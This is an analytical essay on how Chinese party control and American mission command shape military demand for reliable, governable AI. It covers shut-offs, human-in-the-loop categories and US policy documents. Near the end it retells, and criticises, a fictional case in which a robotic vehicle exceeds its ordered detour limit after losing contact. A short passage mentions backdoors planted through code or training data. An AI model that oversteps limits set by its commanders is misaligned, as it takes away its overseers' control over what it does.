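# Party control, mission command and the military demand for controllable AI in China and the United States

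## Two ways of commanding an army, and what it means to control an AI system

China and the United States are both putting artificial intelligence into weapons, intelligence analysis and command systems. Their armed forces have very different ideas, at least on paper, of how much a subordinate should decide alone. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) answers to the Chinese Communist Party and keeps decisions near the top, while American doctrine asks junior officers to use their own judgment when a plan no longer fits events. Some analysts argue from this contrast that a force that distrusts initiative in its officers will also distrust it in software, so the PLA must want more control over its AI than US forces want over theirs, or a different kind of control. If they are right, Chinese leaders have a self-interested reason to keep military AI obedient, whatever they think of foreign proposals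 for arms control.

### Mission command and centralized command

In military usage, "command and control" means a commander's authority over subordinate units. Armies differ over how much that commander should decide himself. Kikuchi (2024), in *Mission Command in Networked Forces*, takes the two extremes from the naval theorist Milan Vego. In centralized command, one senior commander or headquarters holds the authority, orders prescribe each unit's actions in detail, and subordinates refer anything unforeseen to their superiors. In decentralized command, orders are short, and subordinates act without waiting for instructions or reporting constantly, because they share an understanding of the mission's purpose. Modern armies call the decentralized approach mission command.

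The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) traces the idea to Prussia. After Napoleon beat the Prussians at Jena, reformers looked for a way to command large armies over very wide battlefields, and concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, turned this into a method called *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics". He thought that no plan held with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, and that a commander who kept intervening took on other people's work and soon had more than he could do. So the superior set a goal, a time limit and the resources, and the officer below chose the method and could even break earlier instructions if the situation called for it. The German army wrote the practice into its regulations in 1888.

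In the American version of mission command, mission orders state the result a commander wants and leave the method to the subordinate. The Army's example is an 1864 letter in which Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up a Confederate army and push deep into enemy country, let him choose how, and asked only to see his plan. Mission command also relies on commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state. Commanders write it themselves, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it, because it sets the limits within which they may improvise.

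Disciplined initiative is the duty to improvise within those limits. Subordinates follow the plan until they see that it no longer suits the situation, then call their commander to propose a change if there is time. If they cannot reach the commander, or the chance is about to pass, they act on their own. The Army wants them to act even when in doubt, provided they stay within the commander's intent. This depends on mutual trust. Commanders delegate more to people whose judgment they have seen, and subordinates take risks when they expect their commander to support them after honest mistakes.

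Mission command still allows tight control. Under ADP 6-0, a commander decides how much freedom to give subordinates by weighing factors such as risk, legal ambiguity, the unit's training and the level of trust. A helicopter assault or a river crossing under fire needs close synchronization, unlike a pursuit. The commander can delegate authority but stays responsible for what subordinates do with it.

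Kikuchi takes from the military historian Martin van Creveld's *Command in War* (1985) the idea that every way of commanding an army leaves some uncertainty, and that the choice between them determines who bears it. Senior commanders who centralize reduce their own uncertainty by taking decisions away from the people below, which leaves "less certainty at the bottom". Decentralizing works only if headquarters accepts knowing less. For example, a company might have orders to hold a bridge until told otherwise. Headquarters knows where the company is, but if the captain sees the enemy crossing a mile upstream, he doesn't know whether he may move. If his orders were instead to keep the enemy from crossing the river, he could move at once, but headquarters would no longer know where he was.

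The PLA's preference for certainty at the top has a political origin. The army belongs to the Communist Party, not the Chinese state, and its highest command is the Central Military Commission, a party body chaired by Xi Jinping. Party committees and political commissars extend the party's authority down into the units. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future...*, a summary of research at the think tank RAND, find that some PLA researchers now recommend mission command as the answer to faster, data-heavy war. But Beijing wants political control through centralized command, and the RAND team expects the PLA to adopt mission command unevenly and incompletely. American practice also differs from doctrine. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend,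 then head of the Army's training and doctrine command, conceded that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere".

### What "controllable" means

An officer who asks for controllable AI may mean either reliability or governability. Reliability is how well a system does what it was built to do under the conditions of its use. Governability is people's ability to detect and stop unintended behavior. Both terms appear in the ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, a reliable capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. A governable capability fulfills its intended function, but the department must also be able to notice and prevent effects it didn't intend,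 and to "disengage or deactivate" a system already in use if it starts behaving in ways nobody planned.

That wording doesn't specify who or what stops the system. The Defense Innovation Board, the advisory body that drafted the principles in 2019, had written of "human or automated" deactivation, but the Pentagon dropped the phrase. According to Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense*, the Board accepted that people cannot always take part in each decision because of scale, speed and cost, and wanted systems that could shut themselves down when they went off course. An automatic cut-out may prevent an accident, but it doesn't give a general any say in when the machine stops, and arguments about party control of an army are largely about who has that say.

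A weapon can be reliable without being governable, ​or the reverse. Loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area until they find a target and then dive on it, are an example. One model might strike the right target almost every time but be ungovernable after launch, because it has no receiver and nobody can call it back. Another might often mistake buses for missile launchers, yet still be governable because an operator watches its video and can abort any dive. A designer with a fixed budget may have to choose between more testing and a better radio.

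The newest official American definitions appear in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed in June 2026. It defines reliability much as above, and "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and its results, and to take corrective action. This is close to governability, and so narrower than the everyday sense of controllable AI, which includes both reliability and governability. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande point out in *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, that the requirement covers the AI systems themselves, including software that picks targets for a whole fleet of drones, as well as the munitions. The memorandum also orders agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which US forces depend, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge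 and approval. The concern here is a supplier's power over the system. Two governments can both want a great deal of control over AI while disagreeing about who should hold it and what it should guard against.

A third vocabulary describes where a person stands in the decision to strike. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches it to the categories of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons:

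- **Human in the loop:** the weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Pentagon calls such weapons semi-autonomous.
- **Human on the loop:** the weapon can select and engage targets by itself, while an operator watches and can halt it.
- **Human out of the loop:** once someone has activated it, the weapon selects and engages targets with no further human intervention. The Israeli Harpy drone, which has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably fits this description, as the legal and policy journal Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes.

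None of these positions guarantees that a system is governable or reliable. A "fire and forget" missile counts as human in the loop because a person chose its target, yet there may be no way to stop it in flight. US policy does not require a human in the loop. Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which is a much looser requirement than manual control.

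### Two versions of the claim

The claim that command culture shapes the demand for controllable AI can mean that some militaries want controllable AI more than others do, or that they want different kinds of control, and the two meanings are easy to confuse.

Under the "more control" version, the PLA and US forces want the same kind of control over AI systems, but the PLA wants it more. Chinese commanders would be more willing than American commanders to accept a slower, more expensive or less capable system in exchange for the same improvement in reliability or governability.

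In the "different kind" version, the two forces might value control equally but want different kinds of it. The PLA would care most about governability from above, meaning that a senior headquarters can see what a system is doing, change its orders and shut it down. US forces would care most that a system carries out the commander's purpose when nobody can correct it, which is mainly a matter of reliability, and would leave the decision to stop it to people close to the fighting. Evidence for this version would not show that the PLA wants more control overall.

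Either way, a military's demand for control means the speed, money or capability it will give up to get that control. US practice includes an example of each.

Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary a week after NSPM-11 ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. He feared that faster fielding would shorten testing and limit the judgment of commanders and operators. The directive's procedures take time and money. Senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development and again before fielding, and the Pentagon must retest a system if machine learning changes how it operates. The deputy secretary may waive the senior review for "urgent military need", which suggests that the Pentagon is less willing to accept the delay and expense when it needs a weapon urgently.

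Just Security's example of capability is the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself under an operator's supervision. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target, so users forgo something the drone can do. Just Security adds that such restraints often come from technical limits. A force that holds back a drone because its software makes mistakes may not particularly value human control.

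To judge how much a military values control over its AI systems, we need to know how much effectiveness it gives up to keep that control. Suppose that human approval of every target cuts a drone unit's strikes from 100 a day to 60, because enemy jamming keeps breaking the link. A force that still requires approval gives up 40 strikes a day, which suggests that it values control highly. If another force has better links and loses only five strikes, the same requirement is much weaker evidence that it values control. A fair comparison therefore needs systems of similar ability facing similar conditions, and these are hard to find.

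Published statements are easy to make, so they cannot measure demand by themselves. At a United Nations meeting in April 2018, Chinese diplomats said they wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, their definition covered only weapons that could not be terminated once started, were indiscriminate in their effects, and could learn to exceed human expectations. Kania observes that no military appears to want a weapon that nobody can stop, so the ban would not have required the PLA to give up anything it wanted. American statements can commit the country to just as little. In 2016, US diplomats described "appropriate" human judgment as a deliberately vague standard. The claim in NSPM-11 that rivals use military AI with little regard for human oversight is an assertion about those rivals, and it doesn't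 show what Americans would give up for controllable AI.

### What each version predicts

| Evidence | If the PLA wants more control | If the PLA wants a different kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Military writings | Chinese authors are readier than American ones to recommend slower adoption or weaker systems for the sake of control. | Chinese authors dwell on machines that escape higher command; American authors dwell on machines that fail the commander's purpose. |
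| Purchases | For comparable systems, the PLA spends more on testing, data links and shut-off devices, and leaves more autonomous functions unused. | PLA buyers ask for monitoring and overrides that reach senior headquarters; US buyers ask for proven performance when the link is down. |
| Weapons rules | Chinese rules forbid more, require more approvals and allow fewer exceptions. | The rules differ mainly in who may authorize, alter or stop a system, and at what level. |

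Purchases deserve the most weight because they involve a real sacrifice, but they are also the hardest to see. Kania warns that an observer cannot tell from a weapon's appearance how much it does without a human. Writings are plentiful but are weaker evidence, except where an author names a drawback and argues for accepting it. Rules are hard to compare because the two countries are not equally secretive. The United States publishes Directive 3000.09. Its latest public text still appears to be the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), although the 90 days for revising it ran out in early September 2026. Kania knew of no Chinese counterpart in 2020. The PLA may have had none, or may have kept one secret.

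The "more control" version is easier to refute than the "different kind" version. Evidence that the PLA fields weapons with less testing and less human supervision than US forces require of similar weapons, under similar conditions, would seriously weaken that version. The "different kind" version could be consistent with that evidence and with almost any other, because any two armies will differ somewhere in how they manage their machines. Differences should count in its favor only if they are the ones we would expect from the two command cultures, with China keeping control with senior commanders and the United States relying on the system's fidelity to intent and on the people nearest the fight.

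## How party control of the army could become a demand for controllable AI

The case for expecting the PLA to insist on controllable AI starts with the party institutions that stop officers from deciding alone. On this view, the institutions reflect distrust, and leaders who distrust officers will also distrust machines. Both the institutions and the distrust exist, although the PLA's best-known criticism of its officers concerns their competence, not their loyalty. The inference from officers to machines is the weakest step, because it holds for only some of the things a leader might fear.

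### Party committees, commissars and the chairman

In a U.S. Army brigade, the commander alone has authority over the unit and answers for everything it does. Lawyers, chaplains and senior sergeants advise the commander but do not share command. A PLA brigade has two leaders of equal authority, a military commander and a political commissar, under a system modeled on the Soviet Red Army's. A party committee votes on the brigade's major decisions, with the commissar as its secretary and the commander as its deputy secretary. According to *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), a U.S. Army paper, both are supposed to accept the vote as final.

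Even routine planning passes through the party. The staff drafts a plan, the party committee reviews it, the political officer approves it on the party's behalf, and the commander gives the final approval. Commissars also manage personnel files, and a promotion that the commander recommends needs their approval and the committee's. They report to the political officer at the next level up, not to the commander, and their reports cover the commander's loyalty. Battalions and companies have political instructors who do similar work, while platoons have only a small group of party members.

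Commissars are officers themselves, usually with experience leading a platoon or company, and they also look after morale, discipline and welfare, so a commissar's presence doesn't prove that the party suspects the commander. But the system makes it hard for one person to commit a unit without someone else knowing. It also slows decisions because two leaders and a committee have to agree, and the U.S. Army paper reports that the PLA is looking at AI as a way to speed up its decisions. The paper relies partly on PLA regulations and handbooks from 1995 to 2004, so current practice may differ in detail.

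In an emergency, a PLA commander or political officer may decide alone, provided the party committee reviews the decision afterwards. Party control therefore doesn't require the party's approval before every action. *The Human Dimension of the PLA*, from the US Air Force research institute CASI, summarizes a 2024 student paper by Major Eric Hinckley. According to the paper, PLA reports from late 2020 described commanders of surface-to-air missile batteries who could fire without waiting for approval from division headquarters. If that is right, the PLA will let junior officers act on their own when waiting would lose the fight, at least when it can hold them to account later.

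Under the "chairman responsibility system", the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the final word on military affairs, and the other members answer to him. In Sinocism's *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge*, Holly Snape finds that party texts under Xi call the system the "fundamental mechanism for realizing" the party's absolute leadership of the military. The system existed before Xi, but he revived it. Mulvenon, in *The Cult of Xi and the Rise of the CMC Chairman Responsibility*, describes a dramatic new emphasis on it at the party congress of October 2017. The next month the commission issued a guideline, quoted in The Diplomat (2017), telling the whole military to "follow Chairman Xi's command, answer to his order, and never let him worry". In the guideline, the commission also told troops to be "reliable", by which the party means loyal, a sense that has little to do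 with the reliability of an AI system.

Xi cannot personally watch an army of two million. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the commission, which then had 11 members, oversaw 2.3 million people in large part through its General Office, a staff body whose influence grew under Xi. Auditors and military courts also gained independence from the commanders they check. An earlier article by Mulvenon explains that the responsibility system provides for "supervision" and "inspection" to identify anyone who obstructs the chairman's instructions.

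Analysts often treat all this as a measure of Xi's trust in the PLA. Mulvenon (2022), in *CCP Decision-Making and the 20th Party Congress*, records that a US congressional commission asked in January 2022 how far Xi trusted the PLA to be loyal, and wanted the answer to cover his revival of the chairman responsibility system. Kou, in *Xi Jinping in Command*, uses the economists' idea of a principal-agent problem, in which someone (the principal) delegates work to an agent who knows more about it and may want something different. Xi may have motives other than distrust. In 2015 Mulvenon saw the slogan as part of a campaign to present Xi as the strongest leader since Mao, and a leader can gather power for its own sake. The purges of senior officers from 2023 to 2026 strengthen the case that he also distrusts some of them.

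### The PLA's complaints about its officers

The PLA criticizes itself in public, mostly in Chinese and for its own members. An article in War on the Rocks describes how the criticism travels. A general assessment first appears in full sentences, attributed to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, and later shrinks to a slogan. Readers who missed the full version may take the slogan for propaganda and skip it, as Dennis Blasko, a former U.S. Army attaché in Beijing, told the same congressional commission. The best known of these slogans, the "five incapables", dates from the mid-2010s. It charges that some officers cannot do five things:

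- **Judge the situation:** they cannot work out from incomplete reports what is happening and what it means for their unit.
- **Understand the intentions of higher authorities:** they know what the order says but not what it is for.
- **Make operational decisions:** they cannot settle on a course of action.
- **Deploy forces:** they cannot turn a decision into the right units in the right places.
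- **Deal with unexpected situations:** they are lost when events depart from the plan.

The charge in each of these slogans is incompetence, rather than disobedience, plotting or belonging to the wrong faction. *Three Dates, Three Windows*, a U.S. Army analysis, likewise interprets such slogans as being about whether the PLA's leaders can fight and win a modern war. Major Brandon Amico, in a 2024 thesis that CASI summarizes, interprets the five incapables as showing a lack of trust in commanders' ability to carry out mission command. The two readings are compatible, because a general can doubt a colonel's judgment without doubting his loyalty.

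The list is poor evidence that the PLA doesn't want initiative, because mission command requires officers to grasp a superior's purpose, make decisions, and cope with surprises. An army that wanted its officers only to carry out detailed instructions would have less reason to complain that they lack these skills. The list suggests that some PLA leaders would delegate more if they had better officers, which fits the interest in mission command among PLA researchers.

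Other slogans express doubts about loyalty. Blasko traces the general self-assessments back to 2006, when they expressed doubt that the PLA could win in modern combat. More recent ones express doubt about both the ability of "some" leaders to command in battle and the PLA's loyalty to the party. So the party complains about both its officers' competence and their loyalty, but the five incapables are evidence only of the complaint about competence.

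### From officers to machines

Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, argued that the PLA's command culture might make it cautious about fully autonomous weapons, whatever China's diplomats said. Her article, *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania 2018), appeared on the website Lawfare on April 17, 2018, four days after China proposed its narrow UN ban. She wrote that PLA command culture puts centralized control first and that, without a culture of trust, the PLA hesitates to accept "the uncertainty associated with giving humans higher degrees of autonomy, let alone machines". She expected it to concentrate on the security and controllability of its weapons, though it seemed fairly comfortable with having people supervise a weapon instead of directing it.

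Kania's second reason, given in the same passage, was that AI was still too immature and brittle for fully autonomous weapons to be an advantage. That would restrain any army, whether or not it had political commissars. We therefore can't tell from Chinese caution in 2018 whether command culture contributed to it.

Five months earlier, in *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) had drawn two opposite conclusions from the same culture. Leaders who dislike delegating to people might be reluctant to "delegate" to AI, especially since they kept missiles and the main space, cyber and electronic warfare forces directly under the Central Military Commission. But AI might also appeal to them as a way around people they don't trust, which is the idea behind the substitution thesis. Restating the argument in 2020, Kania wrote only that Chinese leaders "may" be disinclined to hand control to individuals,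 let alone machines, for fear of losing the party's "absolute command". In the same paper, she found no clear evidence that the PLA was more eager than other militaries to take humans out of decisions.

This is a hypothesis about how a command culture would react to a new technology. Her 2020 paper cites a Chinese article that suggests the same thing, a 2018 piece on the "political attributes" of military AI in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School. Metcalf's *The PRC considers military AI ethics* (2022) covers a debate among PLA writers over whether they can trust autonomy at all. But the reasons officials give in public can differ. In March 2026 the defense ministry spokesman Jiang Bin objected to the unrestricted military use of AI, saying that it erodes ethics and responsibility in war. Tencent News carried his statement in *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*.

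Whether distrust of officers carries over to machines depends on what causes it. Superiors distrust an officer partly because he may want something they don't, such as a promotion for his patron or a different leader in Beijing. A missile's guidance software has no such motives. But superiors also distrust an officer because they can't be sure what he will do when they aren't watching, and a machine may be no more predictable. If its behavior comes from training on data, even its designers may not be able to say how it will react to something new.

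Read as a claim about this uncertainty, Kania's sentence is a sensible argument with a limit that her critics and supporters could both accept. A leader who hates surprises has reason to avoid an unpredictable machine, but also to prefer a predictable machine to an unpredictable officer. Command culture would make the PLA wary of AI only where AI is harder to predict than the officers who would otherwise do the job. Kania recognized part of this when she allowed that the PLA might someday trust AI more than people, though she thought the unpredictability of complex systems could still cause trouble.

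A better argument for the step to machines is that the party's tools for controlling officers don't work on software. The party selects officers, keeps files on them, and decides whether to promote or demote them, but a drone has no career to lose. The emergency rule works for a battery commander because he knows that a committee will review his decision afterwards, whereas the prospect of review won't make software more careful. The party therefore has to rely on testing instead of selection, and on the ability to stop the system instead of discipline. This could make it stricter with a machine than with an officer it has vetted for 20 years. American commanders face much the same problem, though, because mission command depends on trust, which is just as hard to extend to new software.

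The closest case so far to a disloyal machine came in 2017, when the Chinese company Tencent shut down two chatbots, one from the Chinese firm Turing Robot and one from Microsoft, after comments that called the party "corrupt and incompetent". A chatbot had also answered "No" when asked whether it loved the party. The problem for the party was what people heard from the chatbots. There was no conspiracy, and Tencent could simply switch the programs off. What a program says about the party matters little if the program picks out radars in satellite images, but it would matter a great deal in an application that Kania found in one Chinese article, in which AI provides ideological work or psychological counseling to small, scattered units. That AI would be doing part of a commissar's job, so the demand for reliability would include a demand that it say the right things about the party.

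### Disloyalty, incompetence and unauthorized war

A leader who won't let subordinates act alone may fear that they are disloyal, that they are incompetent, or that one of them will start a war without permission. These fears often appear together in writing about the PLA, but they lead to different demands on an AI system.

Fear of incompetence leads mainly to a demand for reliability. People die if an air-defense officer mistakes an airliner for a bomber, or if a target-recognition program does. The remedy for the program's errors is better data, harder testing and a narrower set of uses. An off switch helps only if someone notices the error before the missile hits. Every army wants its systems to work, so this fear alone is no reason to expect a stronger demand in China than in the United States.

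The five incapables do suggest where the PLA might want the off switch, however. Suppose a battery commander can abort an engagement from his own console. If his superiors believe he can't judge a situation or deal with surprises, they won't trust him to use that control well, and they will want one at headquarters. Better-educated officers would reduce the problem, but Kania pointed out in 2017 that AI-enabled systems often need more skilled people to run them, so the standard may rise as well. She also wrote that when information technology let senior PLA commanders see further down the ranks, they used it for skip-echelon command, bypassing intermediate levels to send orders directly to low-level units. Doubts about competence could therefore produce a demand for governability from above, which is the "different kind" version of the claim. These doubts don't show that the PLA would give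 up more speed or capability than US forces to get it.

**Unauthorized action** can come from a loyal and capable officer. A pilot may decide that a foreign aircraft is about to fire, shoot first, and start a war the leadership didn't choose. A 2020 paper by Major Brian Hockersmith, which CASI summarizes, gives a possible Chinese case. In 2014 PLA troops pushed into Ladakh, in northern India, on the day Xi arrived in the country for a state visit. Hockersmith takes this as evidence that commanders sometimes act independently of the political leadership. It may be, but the embarrassing timing alone doesn't show who approved the move, and Xi may have known about it.

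A machine could cause the same kind of crisis without anyone deciding to. This fear is the clearest reason to demand governability, because senior leaders need to be able to withhold permission, see what the system is doing, and call it back before it fires. It is also a reason to demand reliability wherever the link might fail, because a drone that has lost contact must stay within its limits by itself. The stakes are highest with nuclear weapons, and in 2020 Kania thought it "all but certain" that Xi would remain the human in the loop for decisions on their use. In a separate study of China's nuclear command systems, Kania wrote that new technology for early warning and secure communications might be stabilizing if it gave Chinese leaders more confidence in those systems. She also warned that complex, untested technology could increase the risk of miscalculation.

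A government can want controllable AI without having a party army. A stated purpose of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is to reduce the chance of failures that lead to unintended engagements, and an American president has as much reason as Xi to fear a war started by a malfunctioning drone. Party control might still affect who gives permission to fire. A leadership that regards the first shot as a political decision will want to keep that decision with the Central Military Commission, even where an American government might leave it to a regional commander under rules agreed in advance.

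**Disloyalty** is the fear most closely tied to party control, but it creates no direct demand for reliability or governability. A drone that works more reliably and follows orders more closely is also more useful to a mutineer. A leader who fears betrayal therefore has to consider the loyalty of the people with access to its controls.

The party's first concern would be the drone operators. To turn an infantry battalion of 500 soldiers against the leadership, a colonel needs hundreds of people to cooperate, or at least not to understand what they are doing, and he has to get past a political instructor in every company. To turn 500 drones against it, he might need only a dozen operators with the right codes. The party would have fewer people to watch, but each would matter far more. It could extend its existing practices to the control station, for example by requiring codes from both the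 commander and the commissar, or by sending a record of every command to the political officer one level up.

A shut-off at central headquarters would help against a rebel unit, so fear of disloyalty can lead the party back to wanting machines it can control from above. But the shut-off protects the leadership only as long as the people who run it are loyal. Anyone who captured it could disarm the whole force at once, which no single traitor could do to an army of soldiers. The party therefore has to choose the operators more carefully as the shut-off covers more machines.

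Programmers can betray an army before the operators see the system, by hiding an instruction in its code or tampering with its training data. Many of these programmers work outside the PLA. Kania's 2017 report described the voice-recognition company iFlytek, which was licensed to do business with the PLA and was apparently working with it on voice recognition and synthesis. The PLA had also used Hikvision's video surveillance technology to record and analyze training exercises. A brigade's commissar has no authority over the engineers at such companies. Foreign suppliers are even harder to control, and both Kania's 2017 report and her 2020 paper found that China lagged in specialized AI chips.

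The United States has no commissars, yet it also worries about suppliers. NSPM-11 orders that no company be able to disable a military AI system. The PLA differs in how much it worries about its own commanders. Unlike the U.S. Army, it puts a second leader in each unit to report on whether the first is loyal. If party control does shape Chinese military AI, the clearest sign would be who may give a system orders, change its software or shut it down, and whether a political officer has to agree.

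## How mission command could become a demand for reliable AI

Mission command depends on a commander's confidence in people. A commander who tells a captain to keep the enemy from crossing a river, without saying how, relies on the captain's schooling and on having watched him make decisions. Ben Jensen, a professor at the Marine Corps University, called mission command "a management of trust" at an Army symposium in November 2019. According to C4ISRNET's *One key to artificial intelligence on the battlefield* (2019), he asked whether moving choices from people to algorithms was "fundamentally irreconcilable" with mission command. American officers who want to command machines as they command people have to find a substitute for that confidence. They could end up asking for less control over AI than a centralized army would, or for more.

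### The seven principles applied to a machine

The U.S. Army's ADP 6-0 bases mission command on seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (Bunker, 2020) examines which of them could apply to armed robots. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) repeats most of this exercise from an Australian point of view and is more optimistic.

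Commanders judge a soldier's competence from training, schooling and past assignments, and they keep revising the judgment. With a machine, they have to rely on testing. Copies of the same program behave much alike, so testing one provides evidence about all of them. But a lieutenant who has led one river crossing can probably manage a slightly different river, whereas a program may fail because of a difference that no person would notice. Every copy may then fail in the same way. An update may also change the behavior that the testers approved.

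Bunker and Hepworth's team agree that mutual trust doesn't carry over to machines, because a machine can't trust its commander. The loss of that trust may not matter much, because software doesn't need its commander's backing before it will act. The commander's trust in a subordinate is harder to replace. Bunker wrote that machines do not "understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice", in a passage quoted by the Association of the U.S. Army (AUSA). An officer who knows a sergeant's character can guess what he will do in a situation they have never discussed, but has only a machine's record to go on. Kikuchi points out that commanders who lack trust and shared understanding tend to micromanage, giving orders that specify the method as well as the goal.

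Soldiers reach a shared understanding through common doctrine, a common vocabulary and open argument, in which juniors may contradict their seniors. To share in that understanding, a machine would need a working model of the mission and a way to show the commander what the model contains. Hepworth and colleagues concede that researchers have so far measured only how well people understand the machine, using questionnaires. People need preparation too, and an article in War on the Rocks argues that the Army must teach combat leaders the basics of machine learning and collect data on how they make decisions, so that its algorithms can adapt to context.

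Turning commander's intent into a task specification is probably the hardest conversion. People can work from a short statement of intent because they fill in what the commander left out. If the order is to get a casualty to a surgeon fast, a driver knows without being told that he shouldn't drive through a crowd. A machine's specification has to hold in conditions nobody foresaw, which are the conditions that make intent useful. Mission orders raise the same difficulty, because the Army tells commanders to leave out whatever standing procedures cover or everyone already understands. Somebody has to put that knowledge into the machine beforehand, so a short order in the field depends on a long specification written by engineers the commander may never meet.

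For drones, disciplined initiative becomes a set of limits fixed in advance. Before departing from an order, a soldier should consider whether the gain is worth the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation, and whether it serves the higher commander's intent. The Army's model is Sicily in July 1943, when high winds scattered American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever nearby looked German or Italian, and the most exaggerated German reports overstated their numbers tenfold. Few commanders would want a scattered swarm of drones to do the same. They would want limits on where it could go, how long it could operate and what it could attack. Devitt's similarly titled *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes writing such limits before deployment as "advance control directives", a name borrowed from the directives in which patients set out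 their wishes for medical care.

Mission command calls for risk acceptance, but the Army distinguishes a risk from a gamble by whether the commander has a reasonable amount of information about the outcome. By that standard, sending an AI system into conditions unlike those of its tests is a gamble, even if the system can calculate odds and reports high confidence in its estimates.

| Principle | What it becomes for a machine | Does it apply? Bunker | Does it apply? Hepworth and colleagues |
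|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Testing | Yes | Not reassessed |
| Mutual trust | The commander's one-way confidence | No | No |
| Shared understanding | A model of the mission that people can check | Yes and no | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | A task specification that holds in unforeseen conditions | Yes and no | Yes |
| Mission orders | A goal and constraints, with background knowledge built in | Yes and no | Yes |
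| Disciplined initiative | Preset limits | Yes and no | Yes, within bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Calculated odds, with a person deciding which are worth taking | Yes | Yes |

Hepworth's team bases its higher marks on a fictional scenario in which a robotic vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a partly covered route, tells the vehicle to prioritize concealment over speed, and orders it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. Dust slows the vehicle, adding 2–3%, and it carries on. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way around would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, detects that it has not arrived, and takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about the detour partway through and approves.

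A human driver who did this would be showing disciplined initiative, but it is more troubling in a machine because the vehicle exceeded its limit just when nobody could enforce it. If the vehicle may exceed 5% whenever it loses contact, its real limit is some other number. The commander needs to know what that number is, and whether the vehicle would go to 20% or take a track that might be mined. The story is invented, so the successful detour illustrates the intended behavior but gives no evidence that a machine can produce it reliably.

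### Less control, or more?

One conclusion is that an army used to delegating will tolerate autonomous machines and ask for less control over them, because its headquarters already accepts knowing less about what its units are doing. Hepworth and colleagues add that an enemy can jam the link to a robot that needs constant supervision, and that supervision uses up the time automation was meant to save. They want people to command robots by setting goals and bounds instead of controlling each step. The U.S. Army's *Army Futures leveraging mission command for effective Soldier, robot teams* describes a program to fit robots into the Army's normal way of giving orders, so that operating them doesn't take up most of soldiers' attention.

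This conclusion holds only if officers think of the machine as a subordinate rather than as equipment. An army that lets its sergeants improvise still wants rifles that fire every time and artillery fuzes that detonate only as set. The conclusion also requires officers who are used to delegating to keep doing so without mutual trust. An officer who expected machines to earn their autonomy, as soldiers must, would give an unproven one little of it.

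The benefits of delegating to commanders must also carry over to AI. Clark and Patt, in *DoD's JADC2 Strategy Should Empower Mission Command*, argue that delegating to field commanders makes US forces harder for the PLA to predict. But they want to surprise the enemy, and their argument doesn't extend to a machine that surprises its own side. The AI they propose would also only advise. It would adapt "playbooks" from earlier operations, real or simulated, and suggest tactics to a field commander who has lost contact with headquarters. That commander would still decide, with nobody to ask for a second opinion on the software's advice.

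Mission command could instead lead commanders to demand reliable AI. Suppose a lieutenant is leading a platoon with an armed robot, and the enemy jams the radio. In a centralized army with working links, a lieutenant who was unsure of the robot could refer the decision to his superiors, who would then take much of the blame if it went wrong. Under mission command, the lieutenant has to decide and must answer to the company commander for the result, so he needs to know what the robot will do before he sends it out. Neighboring units need to know as well. Lostumbo argues in *Airmen Out-PACED* that mission command suits self-contained units, such as a nuclear submarine, better than bombers, tankers and fighters that have to meet at precise times. A machine that solved its own problem in an unexpected way might miss such a meeting.

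The lieutenant might accept fewer deliveries in exchange for predictability. One hypothetical supply vehicle completes 90 of every 100 trips, but does something nobody predicted on five of the other ten. Another completes only 80, and stops and waits on the other 20. A headquarters running hundreds of vehicles might prefer the first. The lieutenant, whose soldiers walk beside the vehicle, might well choose the second, even though it makes ten fewer deliveries per 100 trips.

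The lieutenant's needs become a military demand for control only if they reach the people who write requirements and sign contracts, since lieutenants do neither. The Army must also hold him accountable in practice, but his superior remains responsible for what he does, and an inquiry might blame the superior or the manufacturer instead. A PLA lieutenant with a jammed radio must also manage his robot without his superiors, so American demand will be higher only if US forces plan to fight out of contact more than the PLA does and design their machines accordingly.

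The two conclusions are partly compatible. An army could ask for less governability from headquarters and more reliability in the field, as the "different kind" version of the claim predicts for the United States. The conclusions conflict over whether a machine should be free to depart from its limits. Officers who reach the first conclusion would let the ambulance vehicle take its 7% detour, while those who reach the second would want it to stop at 5%, or at least to have been given the true limit before it left.

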